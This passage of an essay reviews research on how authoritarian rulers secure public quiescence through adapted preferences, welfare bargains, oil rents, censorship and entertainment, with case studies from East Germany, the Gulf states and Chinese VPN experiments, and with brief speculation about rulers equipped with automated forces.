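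A more practical test is to restore the option. If the fox eats the grapes as soon as somebody lowers them, it never really stopped wanting them. The test works less well on people who have lived without something for decades, since they may turn it down from habit or because they no longer know what to do with it. It also requires someone willing to restore the option, and a ruler who benefits from people's adaptation has a strong incentive not to.

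Elster doubted that rulers could produce such states of mind on purpose. He argued that some mental states, including resigned acceptance, can't be brought about by trying to bring them about. He added that even if subjects' resignation is good for their rulers, this doesn't show that the rulers caused it, unless someone can describe the mechanism. Lukes thought the first argument weak, and it is hard to see why a school couldn't teach children to expect little. The demand for a mechanism is fair, and John Stuart Mill had already met it for one case in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Mill wrote that Victorian men wanted willing wives and not just obedient ones, so they used the whole of women's education to teach submission as an ideal. A wife also depended on her husband for every privilege she had, and could hardly pursue any ambition except through him. Mill described women as living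 in a "chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined". On his account, the teaching worked alongside bribery and intimidation, and it is hard to say how long it would have lasted alone.

### Is a contented slave free?

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty depends on which options are open to someone, including those the person has no wish to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* sets out his distinction between negative liberty, which concerns the area in which a person can act without interference from others, and positive liberty, which concerns who or what controls the person's life. If negative liberty meant only that nobody frustrates your desires, a slave who wanted only what his master allowed would have it, and a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want less. Berlin found this unacceptable and corrected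 his earlier wording to rule it out.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. He argues that if the slave can't become free by adjusting his wants to suit his master, he can't become free by charming the master into leaving him alone either, since in both cases getting what he wants depends on the master's will. Pettit concludes that people lose their freedom wherever someone else could interfere with them at will, however kindly that person behaves. Bales applied this idea of domination to AI systems.

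Defenders of the simpler view, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that a master's power usually makes interference likely, which already reduces the slave's freedom, so no separate idea is needed. But if a master will certainly never interfere, Carter and Kramer can say that his slave loses little or nothing in freedom, whereas Pettit still considers the slave unfree.

The difference would matter in a country run by reliably generous machines. On Pettit's account, its citizens would be unfree even if the machines never refused them anything, because they could not control the machines. He doesn't object to power as such, and thinks a government can tax and regulate its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively control it. On Berlin's corrected view, the machines would also make the citizens less free, provided they had closed off options that nobody wants, such as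 changing how the country is run.

### Convinced or just careful?

The American political scientist James Scott doubted that subordinate people are nearly as contented as they look. His evidence came mainly from slavery, serfdom, untouchability, colonial rule and prisons. He argued that people in these conditions act out deference in front of their masters because it is safe and sometimes profitable. In an Ethiopian proverb he used, a wise peasant bows deeply to a passing lord and silently breaks wind. In slave quarters, taverns and secret religious meetings, such people speak more freely, and some of what they say reaches the public disguised as jokes, songs and folktales. This gap between what people show and what they think resembles what Kuran calls preference falsification.

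Scott distinguished two versions of false consciousness, the idea that dominated people misunderstand their own situation. In the thick version, they believe in the values that justify their subordination. In the thin version, they only think it is natural and inevitable, so they resign themselves to it. He rejected both. Against the thin version, he pointed out that slaves and peasants have often rebelled and nearly always failed, so if they misjudged their position, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned. He also thought people could imagine their masters' world turned upside down, or abolished, without ever having seen an alternative. This challenges La Boétie and the forbidden book in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which both treat ignorance of anything better as a reason people stay quiet.

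Lukes replied that Scott had studied cases where conviction was least likely. Scott himself suggested that someone who obeys because of a large threat or reward doesn't need further reasons to obey. A slave who would be whipped for refusing doesn't have to persuade himself that slavery is good. When coercion is mild or hard to see, people may be more inclined to justify their obedience. Lukes also thought Scott had set up a false choice, since the same person may be cautious about some things and convinced about others.

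Scott did allow two exceptions, in what he called a "paper-thin" theory. Subordinate people may come to accept their position if they have some prospect of rising out of it, or if they have no place where they can talk freely, as in thought-reform camps and some prisons and psychiatric wards. He said neither exception applied to the large systems he had studied. Both could apply to a prosperous country with thorough surveillance, where people expect promotion and never speak unobserved. Scott's evidence is therefore strong against the idea that harsh rule leads people to accept it, but much weaker against the idea that comfortable rule might.

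### Surveys of the disadvantaged

The American psychologist John Jost and his colleagues proposed system justification theory, which holds that people have a psychological need to see the arrangements they live under as fair. This need would operate in comfortable and harsh societies alike. For people at the bottom, it conflicts with their own interests, and one way to reduce the discomfort is to decide that the system is fair. In 2003 Jost and his colleagues predicted that disadvantaged people will therefore sometimes defend the system more strongly than people who benefit from it. If that were generally true, inequality would produce some of the support that sustains it.

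Brandt (2013), in *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?*, used large surveys from the United States over many years and from countries around the world to test the prediction that disadvantaged people are more likely to see the system as legitimate. On average, the relationship was practically zero or ran in the opposite direction. Brandt also checked whether the effect appeared under particular levels of inequality or civil liberties, and found weak evidence, no evidence or evidence to the contrary. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as a failure to replicate the 2003 paper *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance on behalf of the system*. A later study, *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, covered 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. It found that people who placed themselves higher in society saw the system as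 more legitimate, though the pattern varied.

Some evidence still supports the theory, but only for narrower claims than the one that failed. In New Zealand, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, but they didn't support the political system as a whole any more strongly, and Māori supported it least. Some experiments have also found more support for a system among people who depend on it, which would matter if whole populations came to depend on machines.

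It is also unclear what people mean when they endorse a system. Someone who agrees that hard work should bring success may be describing the country she wants rather than the one she lives in. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) found that people of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to defend the existing one. Lower-status Americans were more likely than others to notice the gap between the two systems, and they were more dissatisfied.

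None of this shows that disadvantaged people reject the systems they live under. If, hypothetically, 70% of the rich and 60% of the poor approved of a government, Jost's prediction would fail even though most of the poor approved. Managed contentment needs only broad approval. Surveys can't easily show whether that approval comes from conviction, because people who are careful about what they say are also careful with interviewers.

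A simpler explanation also fits approval that rises with status. The political scientist Adam Przeworski, whom Lukes discusses, argued that workers consent to capitalism because they do gain from it, and that "delusions cannot be perpetuated on a mass scale". In his account, they keep consenting as long as their material interests stay within certain limits, and may stop when they don't. Advantaged people might also approve because it flatters them to think that they earned their position. But if Przeworski is right, much of the quiet that Lukes attributes to altered desires comes from material gains, and it should break down when those gains stop.

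## Buying quiet with prosperity and services

If people put up with a government mainly because they gain from it, a ruler can buy their quiet. Political scientists call this exchange an authoritarian bargain. The regime offers some mix of jobs, cheap food, housing, health care and low taxes, and citizens give up choosing their government, organising against it and criticising it in public. In Mexico, for example, the party that ruled for most of the twentieth century gave unionised workers generous benefits, and their unions backed its limits on political freedom.

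Such a bargain is unwritten, and no court enforces it. If citizens break it by striking or rioting, the ruler can withdraw the benefits and make arrests. If the ruler breaks it by letting prices rise or wages fall, citizens can work slowly, leave the country, protest or revolt. *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains* (Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef, 2007) models the exchange as a repeated game, in which the same two sides keep meeting. This helps explain why either side keeps its word, since a ruler who cheats this year faces the same people next year.

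A ruler doesn't need to buy everyone's support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes the selectorate, the people who have some say in who leads, from the smaller coalition whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader who needs only a few generals and party bosses does better to enrich them than to build clinics for everybody. If the selectorate is large, his supporters also know that he could easily replace them, so they stay loyal for smaller rewards. Keeping the whole population comfortable therefore makes sense only for a ruler who has reason to fear the masses or needs something from them.

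### What quiet costs

Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, a later version of the same work, turned the bargain into a small model. The ruler has an income R from sources such as oil or state companies. He hands S of it to N citizens and chooses a policy x, which may be closer to his wishes or to theirs. If the citizens revolt, they succeed with probability p. They then take all of R and set the policy they like best. If they fail, the ruler pays them nothing and sets the policy he likes best, x_d. The citizens accept the bargain as long as

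u(S/N) + v(x) ≥ p[u(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v(x_d)

Here u is the value they place on money and v the value they place on policy, where 1 means exactly the policy they want. The left side is what they get by staying quiet, and the right side is what they can expect, on average, from a revolt. The ruler looks for the combination of money and political concessions that gives up the least while keeping the left side at least as large as the right.

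Suppose R is $100 billion a year and p, a revolt's chance of success, is one in five. If we ignore policy and assume that every dollar is worth the same to everyone, the ruler must pay pR, or $20 billion, to prevent a revolt. Refusing would cost him the same on average, since he would have a one in five chance of losing $100 billion, so he gains nothing by paying. But most people dislike risk. The citizens would accept somewhat less than $20 billion if it were certain, and the ruler would pay somewhat more to be safe, so there is a range of payments that both prefer to risking a revolt. A revolt would also destroy things, which widens that range.

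In the model, the only punishment for a failed revolt is the loss of benefits. If failure also brought prison and other harm that citizens considered as bad as losing $10 billion, they would accept $12 billion in benefits instead of $20 billion, because a four in five chance of that harm amounts to an expected loss of $8 billion. Force and bribery can therefore replace each other, and a ruler who frightens people more can pay them less.

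Three predictions follow from the full version. A richer ruler pays more because he is a more tempting target and can spare the money more easily, though he may make either more or fewer political concessions. In a larger population, each person's share is smaller, so payments buy less quiet and the ruler pays less. When a revolt becomes more likely to succeed, the ruler offers more money and more political rights.

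### What happened in 80 countries

To test these predictions, Desai and colleagues used data on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, with 828 yearly observations in their main test. They measured benefits by public spending per person on health, education and welfare, and political rights by a standard index of democracy. Their measure of the ruler's income was government revenue other than taxes, which includes profits from state oil companies.

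As expected, where non-tax revenue per person was 10% higher, welfare spending per person was about 2% higher. Higher revenue also went with fewer political rights, but the difference was tiny. Where revenue was twice as high, the rights score was lower by about a hundredth of the scale. With controls for lasting differences between countries, the link between revenue and welfare remained, but the link between revenue and rights was no longer distinguishable from zero. Revenue from oil and state companies seems to pay for benefits more reliably than it holds back political change.

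Two results did not fit the model. Regimes facing more instability offered more political rights, as predicted, but spent less on welfare. This may be because the measure of instability included civil wars, genocides and collapsed governments, and a state in such turmoil can't easily run a health service. Regimes that spent more on their armed forces also spent more on welfare, although a ruler who is better able to defeat a revolt should need to spend less on it. Desai and colleagues take this to mean that such regimes rely more on benefits and less on political openings. It is also a reason not to assume that strong rulers stop spending on welfare, at least while their armies consist of people.

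The study measured spending and formal rights, so it doesn't establish that anyone was content. It also cites surveys by other researchers in which support for revolution fell with economic growth but fell more with political liberalisation. If that is right, a ruler who offers money alone is using the weaker of the two methods.

### Oil and the rentier state

Some governments can afford an unusually generous bargain because they hardly need their citizens' money. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) adopts Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state as a country where foreigners pay the government directly for something the country owns, and only a few people produce this income while the rest distribute or spend it. Oil fits the definition well, but coffee usually doesn't, because growing it takes many workers and the earnings mostly go to private farmers and traders. Giacomo Luciani,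 who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Beblawi, argued that a government that doesn't tax people faces fewer demands to account for itself.

Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. He estimated that a state as dependent on oil exports as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, as the idea of the rentier state would suggest.

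He then tried to find out how oil does this. Governments might use oil money to buy people off with low taxes and high spending, or to pay for soldiers. When he added taxes on income, profits and goods to his calculation, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending shrank it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These tests are crude and their samples differ, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. They also give little reason to think that spending on comfort matters much more than spending on force. The effect of taxes faded within two or three years, and some specialists on the Middle East doubted that taxes had any such effect, because heavy taxes there had caused revolts without producing demands for democracy.

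Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time. Countries with oil might differ from others in some lasting way, such as their colonial history, that explains both their politics and their dependence on oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pressed this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to hold back democracy.

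Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those years could not show an effect. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from non-Western oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach rulers. Andersen and Ross found that between 1940 and 1980 oil producers and other countries became democratic at nearly the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person. The effect also appeared when they compared each country with itself over time.

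This reply would be weak without the history of nationalisation, because researchers who look for a turning point after seeing the data can usually find one. Nationalisation gives an independent reason to expect a change at about that time, and it fits the theory, since oil can't help a ruler buy quiet if the profits go to a company in London. By 2013 Ross, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considered the evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable to be robust. But according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

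### Cheap bread and bad coffee in East Germany

East Germany had almost no oil, so it had to pay for public quiet out of what its people produced. Its leaders had learned the risk of demanding too much in June 1953. They had raised work quotas without raising pay, and strikes spread across the country until Soviet tanks put them down. When Erich Honecker took over in 1971, he made higher living standards the party's main task. The state built many flats, expanded child care, and kept rents and basic food prices low and nearly unchanged for decades.

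People soon treated these things as the least the state owed them. In 1977, after a frost in Brazil pushed up world coffee prices, the East German government replaced its cheapest coffee with a mixture of about half coffee and half substitutes such as roasted grain. Citizens sent angry complaints, and the mixture disappeared after world prices fell. East Germans had no constitutional right to real coffee, but they had come to expect it, and they compared theirs with the coffee that relatives in West Germany sent them in parcels.

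People feel little gratitude for a benefit they take for granted, but they still get angry when they lose it. The East German leadership therefore found it hard to raise prices, and it borrowed from Western banks to cover part of the cost of keeping them low. In October 1989 the head of the State Planning Commission, Gerhard Schürer, warned the party's leaders that merely stopping the growth of the foreign debt would mean cutting living standards by 25 to 30% the next year, which would make the country ungovernable. Mass protests had already begun by then. His report probably overstated the debt, but it shows why the leadership was afraid to cut living standards that it couldn't afford.

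The regime never relied on comfort alone. It had a fortified border to stop people leaving, and by 1989 its secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff, so it is hard to say how much of the quiet between 1953 and 1989 came from cheap rent.

### The Gulf monarchies in 2011

The Gulf monarchies could pay far more. In January 2011, days after protesters had driven out Tunisia's president, Kuwait's ruler announced a gift of 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, to every citizen, along with more than a year of free basic food. The gifts officially marked national anniversaries. In February Bahrain's king promised 1,000 Bahraini dinars, about $2,650, to each family. In February and March Saudi Arabia announced two packages worth about $130 billion in total. They included half a million homes, higher public-sector pay, unemployment benefits and 60,000 new jobs in the interior ministry, which runs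 the police.

In Bahrain the money did not prevent protests, which began three days after the king's announcement and within weeks had drawn a large share of the country's citizens. Many protesters belonged to the Shia majority, which complained of discrimination under a Sunni royal family, and they wanted an elected government more than money. In March troops and police from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates arrived, and Bahrain's forces cleared the protesters' camp. In Kuwait, protesters stormed the parliament building that November in a dispute over corruption, and the prime minister resigned, although the ruling family stayed in power.

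The Saudi government used bribery, force and persuasion at the same time in 2011, so we can't tell how much each contributed to its apparent success in keeping the country quiet. When activists called for a day of protest on 11 March, almost nobody in Riyadh turned up. Police had filled the streets, and senior clerics had declared demonstrations un-Islamic. The larger of the two packages came a week later, so it can't explain why people stayed at home that day. Protests continued in the Eastern Province, where much of the Shia minority lives, and security forces killed some of the protesters.

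Oil prices fell in 2014, and in 2016 the Saudi government cancelled bonuses and allowances that public employees' families had come to depend on, then restored them about seven months later. In 2018 it introduced a 5% sales tax, which it tripled in 2020. The government became more repressive, contrary to the theory that taxation brings some political opening because people who pay taxes demand a say. It also loosened social rules, for example by allowing women to drive. Falling revenue had made the bargain less generous without ending it, perhaps because the state could still punish anyone who objected. Desai and colleagues noticed a related pattern in other countries, where rulers short of money granted some political freedom and often took it back once revenues recovered.

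### A ruler with nothing to fear

If nobody can threaten the ruler, p is zero in the model and citizens can expect to gain nothing from a revolt. They should then accept whatever policy the ruler prefers, even without payment. In the simplified example, the required payment falls from $20 billion to zero.

Rulers can also work towards this position. Desai and colleagues treated the chance of a successful revolt as fixed, but an automated police force might change it. If such a force cost $5 billion a year and cut the chance from 20% to 5%, the ruler could reduce his payments from $20 billion to $5 billion and come out $10 billion ahead. Until the machines were ready, he would still have reason to be generous. Citizens might therefore learn little from a rich and growing welfare state about how it will treat them once it no longer needs their cooperation.

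No past ruler has reached this point, partly because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, soldiers and police have been people who could refuse an order. A ruler with automated forces might still depend on the people who build and control his machines. But they would be a very small coalition, and by the reasoning of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, he would do better to make them rich than to feed the whole population.

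A ruler who no longer needs to buy quiet might keep providing for people because he wants to. The rulers in Desai and colleagues' model care only about money and policy, but real ones may also want admiration, believe in a religious duty to provide, or dislike seeing people go hungry. If machines make the state enormously rich, even a weak wish to provide could be enough. Feeding and housing everyone might take a hundredth of the state's resources instead of a fifth, and the model implies that each extra dollar matters less to a richer ruler. This is probably the best reason to expect that rulers could keep people comfortable without needing to. But it depends on the ruler and every successor having some of the same kindness. A ruler who wanted the land or energy for something else could also decide that providing for people used too much of it.

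Habit may protect benefits for a while. Governments rarely abolish pensions, partly because officials know how to run them and have little reason to stop, and an automated welfare system could keep paying for years unless somebody changed its instructions. But much of the difficulty of cutting benefits comes from the anger that cuts provoke, as in East Germany, and a ruler with nothing to fear can ignore anger. A constitution can promise every citizen an income, but citizens cannot enforce that promise if the ruler appoints the judges and controls the machines that carry out court orders. A legal guarantee would be stronger if changing it required several parties to agree, and if at least one of them still needed the citizens' support.

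## Entertainment, censorship and the demand for information

A ruler who pays to keep the public quiet has to go on paying. Keeping people ignorant can be much cheaper, especially if they never look for the information they are missing. Blocking all foreign news is expensive and annoys people who need access to the outside world for their work. If few people want to get past the block, the ruler can leave gaps in it.

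Since 2003 the Great Firewall, part of China's internet censorship, has kept people in China from opening certain foreign websites. By the mid-2010s these included Google, YouTube and nine of the world's twenty most visited news sites. People could get round the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. A VPN cost at most $25 a month, and in 2015 no Chinese law explicitly regulated its use. The government could disrupt VPNs, and did so during the yearly meeting of the People's Congress, but it mostly left them running, presumably because businesses relied on them. Even so, only about 1 to 8% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for a way round the firewall.

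Chen and Yang (2018) explain in *The Impact of Media Censorship* how such low demand can sustain itself. Suppose a student believes that foreign newspapers contain very little that Chinese ones leave out. Reading them would take some money and effort, so she doesn't try and never finds out that she was wrong. She may know that censorship exists, as all but 1% of the students in their survey did, and still underestimate how much it hides from her.

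This is close to La Boétie's claim that nobody longs for what they have never had. But Chen and Yang's version also predicts that reading foreign news briefly would end the student's lack of interest, because she would learn what the news is worth to her.

### Free access in Beijing

To test this, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015, telling them only that the research concerned students' beliefs in an age of globalisation. They excluded from the random assignment 331 students who already had a way round the firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the other 1,476 a free premium VPN for 18 months. It took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically.

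Separately, Chen and Yang encouraged a random two-thirds of the 1,476 students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites and how their coverage differed from the Chinese press. For another two months they sent four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for right answers that students could find within minutes from the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Some students got the VPN without the encouragement, and some got the encouragement but had no way to open the sites.

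Free access alone had little effect. Only 53% of the students who got just the VPN activated it, despite six reminders. Chen and Yang also gave a hundred students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week. The students who used the VPN regularly spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mostly Google, YouTube and social media, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

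Fear does not explain this well. The students knew that the VPN service logged their browsing, yet most of the men and most of the women who used it visited pornographic sites at least once. Chen and Yang also checked whether students were hiding their opinions. When asked directly, 68.9% declined to say that they completely trusted the central government. A method that concealed each person's answer gave almost the same figure, 69.7%. Preference falsification seems to have been rare among these students, at least on this question.

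The newsletters had no visible effect on reading either, so knowing that the sites existed wasn't enough. The quizzes did increase reading. During the quiz period, students with both the VPN and the encouragement read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, those who had activated the VPN went on reading it for 4.4 minutes a week more than students who had activated it without encouragement. The difference lasted until the experiment ended, over a year later. These students read much more in weeks with big stories that the Chinese press couldn't cover, such as the leak of the Panama Papers, which exposed the offshore companies of politicians' relatives.

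When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the encouraged students with VPNs paid to renew it. Nearly 21% of the students who had received only the VPN also renewed, probably to keep Google, social media and entertainment, so renewals are weak evidence of a new interest in politics. The students' reading of foreign news is better evidence, as are their estimates of how much it would add to what they knew. Those estimates rose among students who had read it and stayed low in the control group.

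### Changed minds and quiet dormitories

By the end, encouraged students with VPNs knew more about censored events. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower than other students did and its political performance 1.31 points lower. Their trust in the central government was 21% lower, and they were more likely to think that China's economic and political systems needed fundamental change.

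Not all of their forecasts improved. They predicted that the Shanghai stock index would finish 2017 at about 3,046, which was further from the actual figure of 3,307 than other students' guesses. They were also no more likely to report joining protests or voting in local elections. But they were 13.5 percentage points more likely than the other students to plan on going to graduate school abroad, and 21% of the others had such plans. If people respond to bad news about their rulers by leaving, the rulers may be safer, though losing its best students harms the country.

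These are large changes to come from a few minutes of reading a week. Students who got the encouragement without the VPN answered much like those who got neither, which suggests that the students weren't just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The reading also led the encouraged students to spend more time on Wikipedia, perhaps looking up censored events from the past. Persuasive messages often wear off, but these students kept encountering new ones because they had made a habit of reading.

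Students who read foreign news passed on very little of what they learned to their roommates. Chinese students usually live four to a room, which let Chen and Yang measure how often knowledge spread. If one student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate without access was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. People who don't know about an event can't ask about it, and those who do know tend to assume that everyone does. Students who had VPNs before the experiment also tended to live together. Three-quarters of them had at least one roommate with a VPN, compared with about a quarter of the other students, so much of their talk about foreign news probably reached people who had already seen it.

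Chen and Yang used these results to simulate how many students on a whole campus would know about the Panama Papers. At the start, about 65% would answer a two-choice question correctly, but only about 30% would know the answer, since guessing is right half the time. Free VPNs for everyone would raise the 65% by just 3 percentage points. Free VPNs plus four months of encouragement for everyone would raise it to 98%, and it would stay above 90% even if students then had to pay for access. The simulation assumes that the government does nothing in response, which is unlikely if a whole campus starts reading the *New York Times*.

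Low demand for news therefore protects the regime only as long as nobody raises it. Four quizzes at $2.50 each were enough to raise it among students at one elite university and one slightly less selective one. The firewall also helps keep demand low by stopping foreign newspapers from advertising to Chinese readers. A world without free countries would have no such newspapers, and no outsiders to fund efforts like the quizzes.

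Censors can also create demand for blocked information by accident. The Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, whose work Chen and Yang describe, found that many users got VPNs to keep using it and then visited other blocked sites, such as Twitter, for the first time. These users had shown no interest in forbidden politics, so a censor who wants a quiet population has good reason to leave its entertainment alone.

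### Western television in East Germany

East Germany's leaders took a long time to learn this. In 1961 youth squads from the ruling party tore down hundreds of roof aerials pointing west, because the leadership expected West German television to turn people against it. Many scholars later thought it had. West German programmes were in the viewers' own language, covered East German politics and showed a much richer country every evening. By Orwell's reasoning in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, this standard of comparison should have made viewers restless.

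*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) found the opposite. It used a survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, that a state research institute ran between November 1988 and February 1989 and kept secret. Respondents filled in unmarked forms in groups and put them in a sealed urn. Comparing viewers of West German television with non-viewers would be misleading, since people who already disliked the regime might have been keener to watch.

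Geography offered a better comparison. The area around Dresden lay too far from the West German transmitters, partly behind hills, and East Germans called it the valley of the clueless. Only about a third of respondents there ever watched West German television, compared with nearly all of those elsewhere. Kern and Hainmueller used place of residence as an instrument, meaning something that changes how much people watch but has no other effect on their opinions. In its simplest form, the calculation is

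effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

If, for example, support were 0.1 points higher outside Dresden and the share of viewers 66 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of watching would be 0.1 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.15 points. The estimate applies to people who watched if they could get the signal and didn't otherwise.

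The method fails if Dresden differed in some other way that affected opinions. Kern and Hainmueller found that it resembled other districts in housing, incomes, occupations and pollution, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans rarely moved, so few could have left Dresden for better programmes. An earlier survey included people from Greifswald, a northern town that also had little access to West German television, and replacing the Dresden respondents with them gave a similar result.

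East Germans who watched West German television supported their regime more. Their support was 11 to 15% higher on three questions, about Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and the way the state used its power. Their satisfaction with leisure was also about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale, which suggests the entertainment made life in East Germany easier to bear. Another possible explanation is that news of crime and unemployment put viewers off the West. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but that difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

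Applications to emigrate follow the same pattern. East Germans could lose their jobs for applying. Within the Dresden district, the rate of applications was more than twice as high in counties with no West German television as in counties with at least some. By the late 1980s officials had noticed the connection. In the town of Weissenberg, residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, and the mayor and local party officials asked the state to let it stay because people were now "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

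The regime fell fifteen months later despite the extra support. Kern and two other political scientists, Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal, later studied the protests of 1989 and found no evidence that West German television had encouraged or prevented them. A young person who is somewhat happier with life under a government may still join protests against it when they look likely to succeed.

Western television did have some effect on what East Germans wanted. *A Tear in the Iron Curtain* (Bursztyn and Cantoni, 2016) found that after reunification, households in areas that had received Western broadcasts spent more on the kinds of goods those broadcasts had advertised most. Their total spending was no higher, and the difference in what they bought had disappeared by 1998.

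### Visitors from the West

Visits from relatives had a different effect from television. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, and it simplified the procedure further for some local districts near the border. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann, 2018) compares districts just inside this zone with districts just outside it. Those inside received 13.5% more West German visitors and had about 25% more days of protest in 1989. In the free election of March 1990, the former ruling party's vote share was 9.6% lower there, a gap that lasted for almost a decade. People inside the zone were also less likely to say that society valued duty and hard work, which the regime had promoted heavily.

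All the districts Stegmann studied could receive West German television, so the visitors must have added something that the programmes didn't. He suggests that conversation was a particularly good way to learn about the other system. A television viewer can switch from a report on politics to a film, but a visiting cousin can answer the questions that matter to the person asking, and her account of her own wages and holidays is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

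Stegmann's evidence also has limits, because a fairly small rise in visits went with a much larger rise in protest. Either the visits mattered a great deal or the zone differed in some other way. He found no differences across the boundary in the 1946 vote or the 1953 uprising, and concluded that surveillance, economic expectations and the wish for national unity were unlikely explanations. He also drew 500 imaginary zones at random, and few would have produced effects as large as the real one's.

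Kern and Hainmueller's findings are compatible with Stegmann's, because entertainment can raise satisfaction with life under a regime while contact with outsiders lowers support for the regime, even among the same people. A ruler who relies on contentment would therefore benefit from allowing foreign films but keeping out relatives from abroad, roughly the reverse of what East Germany did in the 1970s.

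### Does entertainment make people happier, or less political?

Kern and Hainmueller studied a country where there was little to do in the evening. In a richer country, more television might just waste people's time. Surveys have often found that heavy viewers are less happy, and happiness researchers have treated watching television as an example of people failing to act in their own interests.

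Chadi and Hoffmann (2026), in *Television, health, and happiness*, studied the effect of television on viewers using the arrival of commercial channels in West Germany. The law barred the new channels from building transmitters, so in the late 1980s they could reach most homes by aerial only where an existing transmitter happened to have a spare powerful frequency. In the area served by the strongest frequency, people watched about 1.6 hours more a week than they otherwise would have, and their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10. They did less housework and showed no sign of worse health. Chadi and Hoffmann conclude that television is usually linked to unhappiness because unhappy people watch more of it.

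Chadi and Hoffmann's estimate implies that one or two extra hours of television a week could make up for a third or more of the satisfaction people lose when they become unemployed. This is hard to believe as a general rule, and they caution that it applies to people who were watching about 20 hours a week and had few channels to choose from. Anything else that made people in the same area happier in 1989 would inflate the figure. But the estimate agrees with the East German result, and both count against the idea that light entertainment leaves people secretly miserable.

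The best evidence on whether entertainment also weakens people's capacity for politics comes from Italy. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei studied the channels the businessman Silvio Berlusconi built up in the early 1980s, which showed films, sport and game shows and almost no news. Some towns could receive the channels several years before others, largely because of where the transmitters stood and which mountains blocked the signal. When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party did better in the towns that had received his channels early, and it continued to do so for several elections.

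The effect came mainly from the groups that watched most, people who were children or already elderly when the channels arrived. As adults, those exposed as children did worse on tests of reading and arithmetic and took less part in civic life. Older viewers seem to have stayed loyal to the channels, which by the 1990s broadcast news that favoured Berlusconi. Nobody could have planned this a decade in advance, so entertainment changed politics here without anyone designing it to.

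It supports part of Postman's argument, since years of light entertainment seem to have left some viewers less able to follow politics. But these viewers still voted, many of them for a newcomer who promised to sweep away the old parties. People who understand less about politics may be easier to lead, but not necessarily by those already in power.

### Rulers who only need to look competent

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many recent dictators have stayed in power mainly by persuading the public that they govern well. Under what they call informational autocracy, the ruler relies much less on terror or official ideology. He holds elections, talks about growth and public services, and hides the repression he does use.

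*How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015) models a leader who may be competent or incompetent. An informed elite knows which he is. Ordinary citizens don't, and have to judge from their living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. An incompetent leader can buy the elite's silence or censor it, pay for propaganda, and equip police to put down revolts. All of these cost money, which lowers the public's living standards and so makes him look less competent. He can survive if economic shocks aren't too severe, and he uses force on ordinary citizens only as a last resort.

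Unlike people who accept an authoritarian bargain, citizens of an informational autocracy are content because they are mistaken, so the truth alone could end their support. Consistent with this, Chen and Yang found that students who read uncensored news thought less of their government's performance. Their results also suggest that the ruler's task is easier than Guriev and Treisman assume, because the elite may talk freely and still change few minds if the public isn't listening.

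Guriev and Treisman report that political killings and imprisonment are less common in more recent dictatorships, and that better-informed citizens see the regime differently from everyone else. The trend can reverse, because a ruler who no longer looks competent may still be able to use force. Russia under Vladimir Putin, one of their main examples, went back to jailing critics openly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

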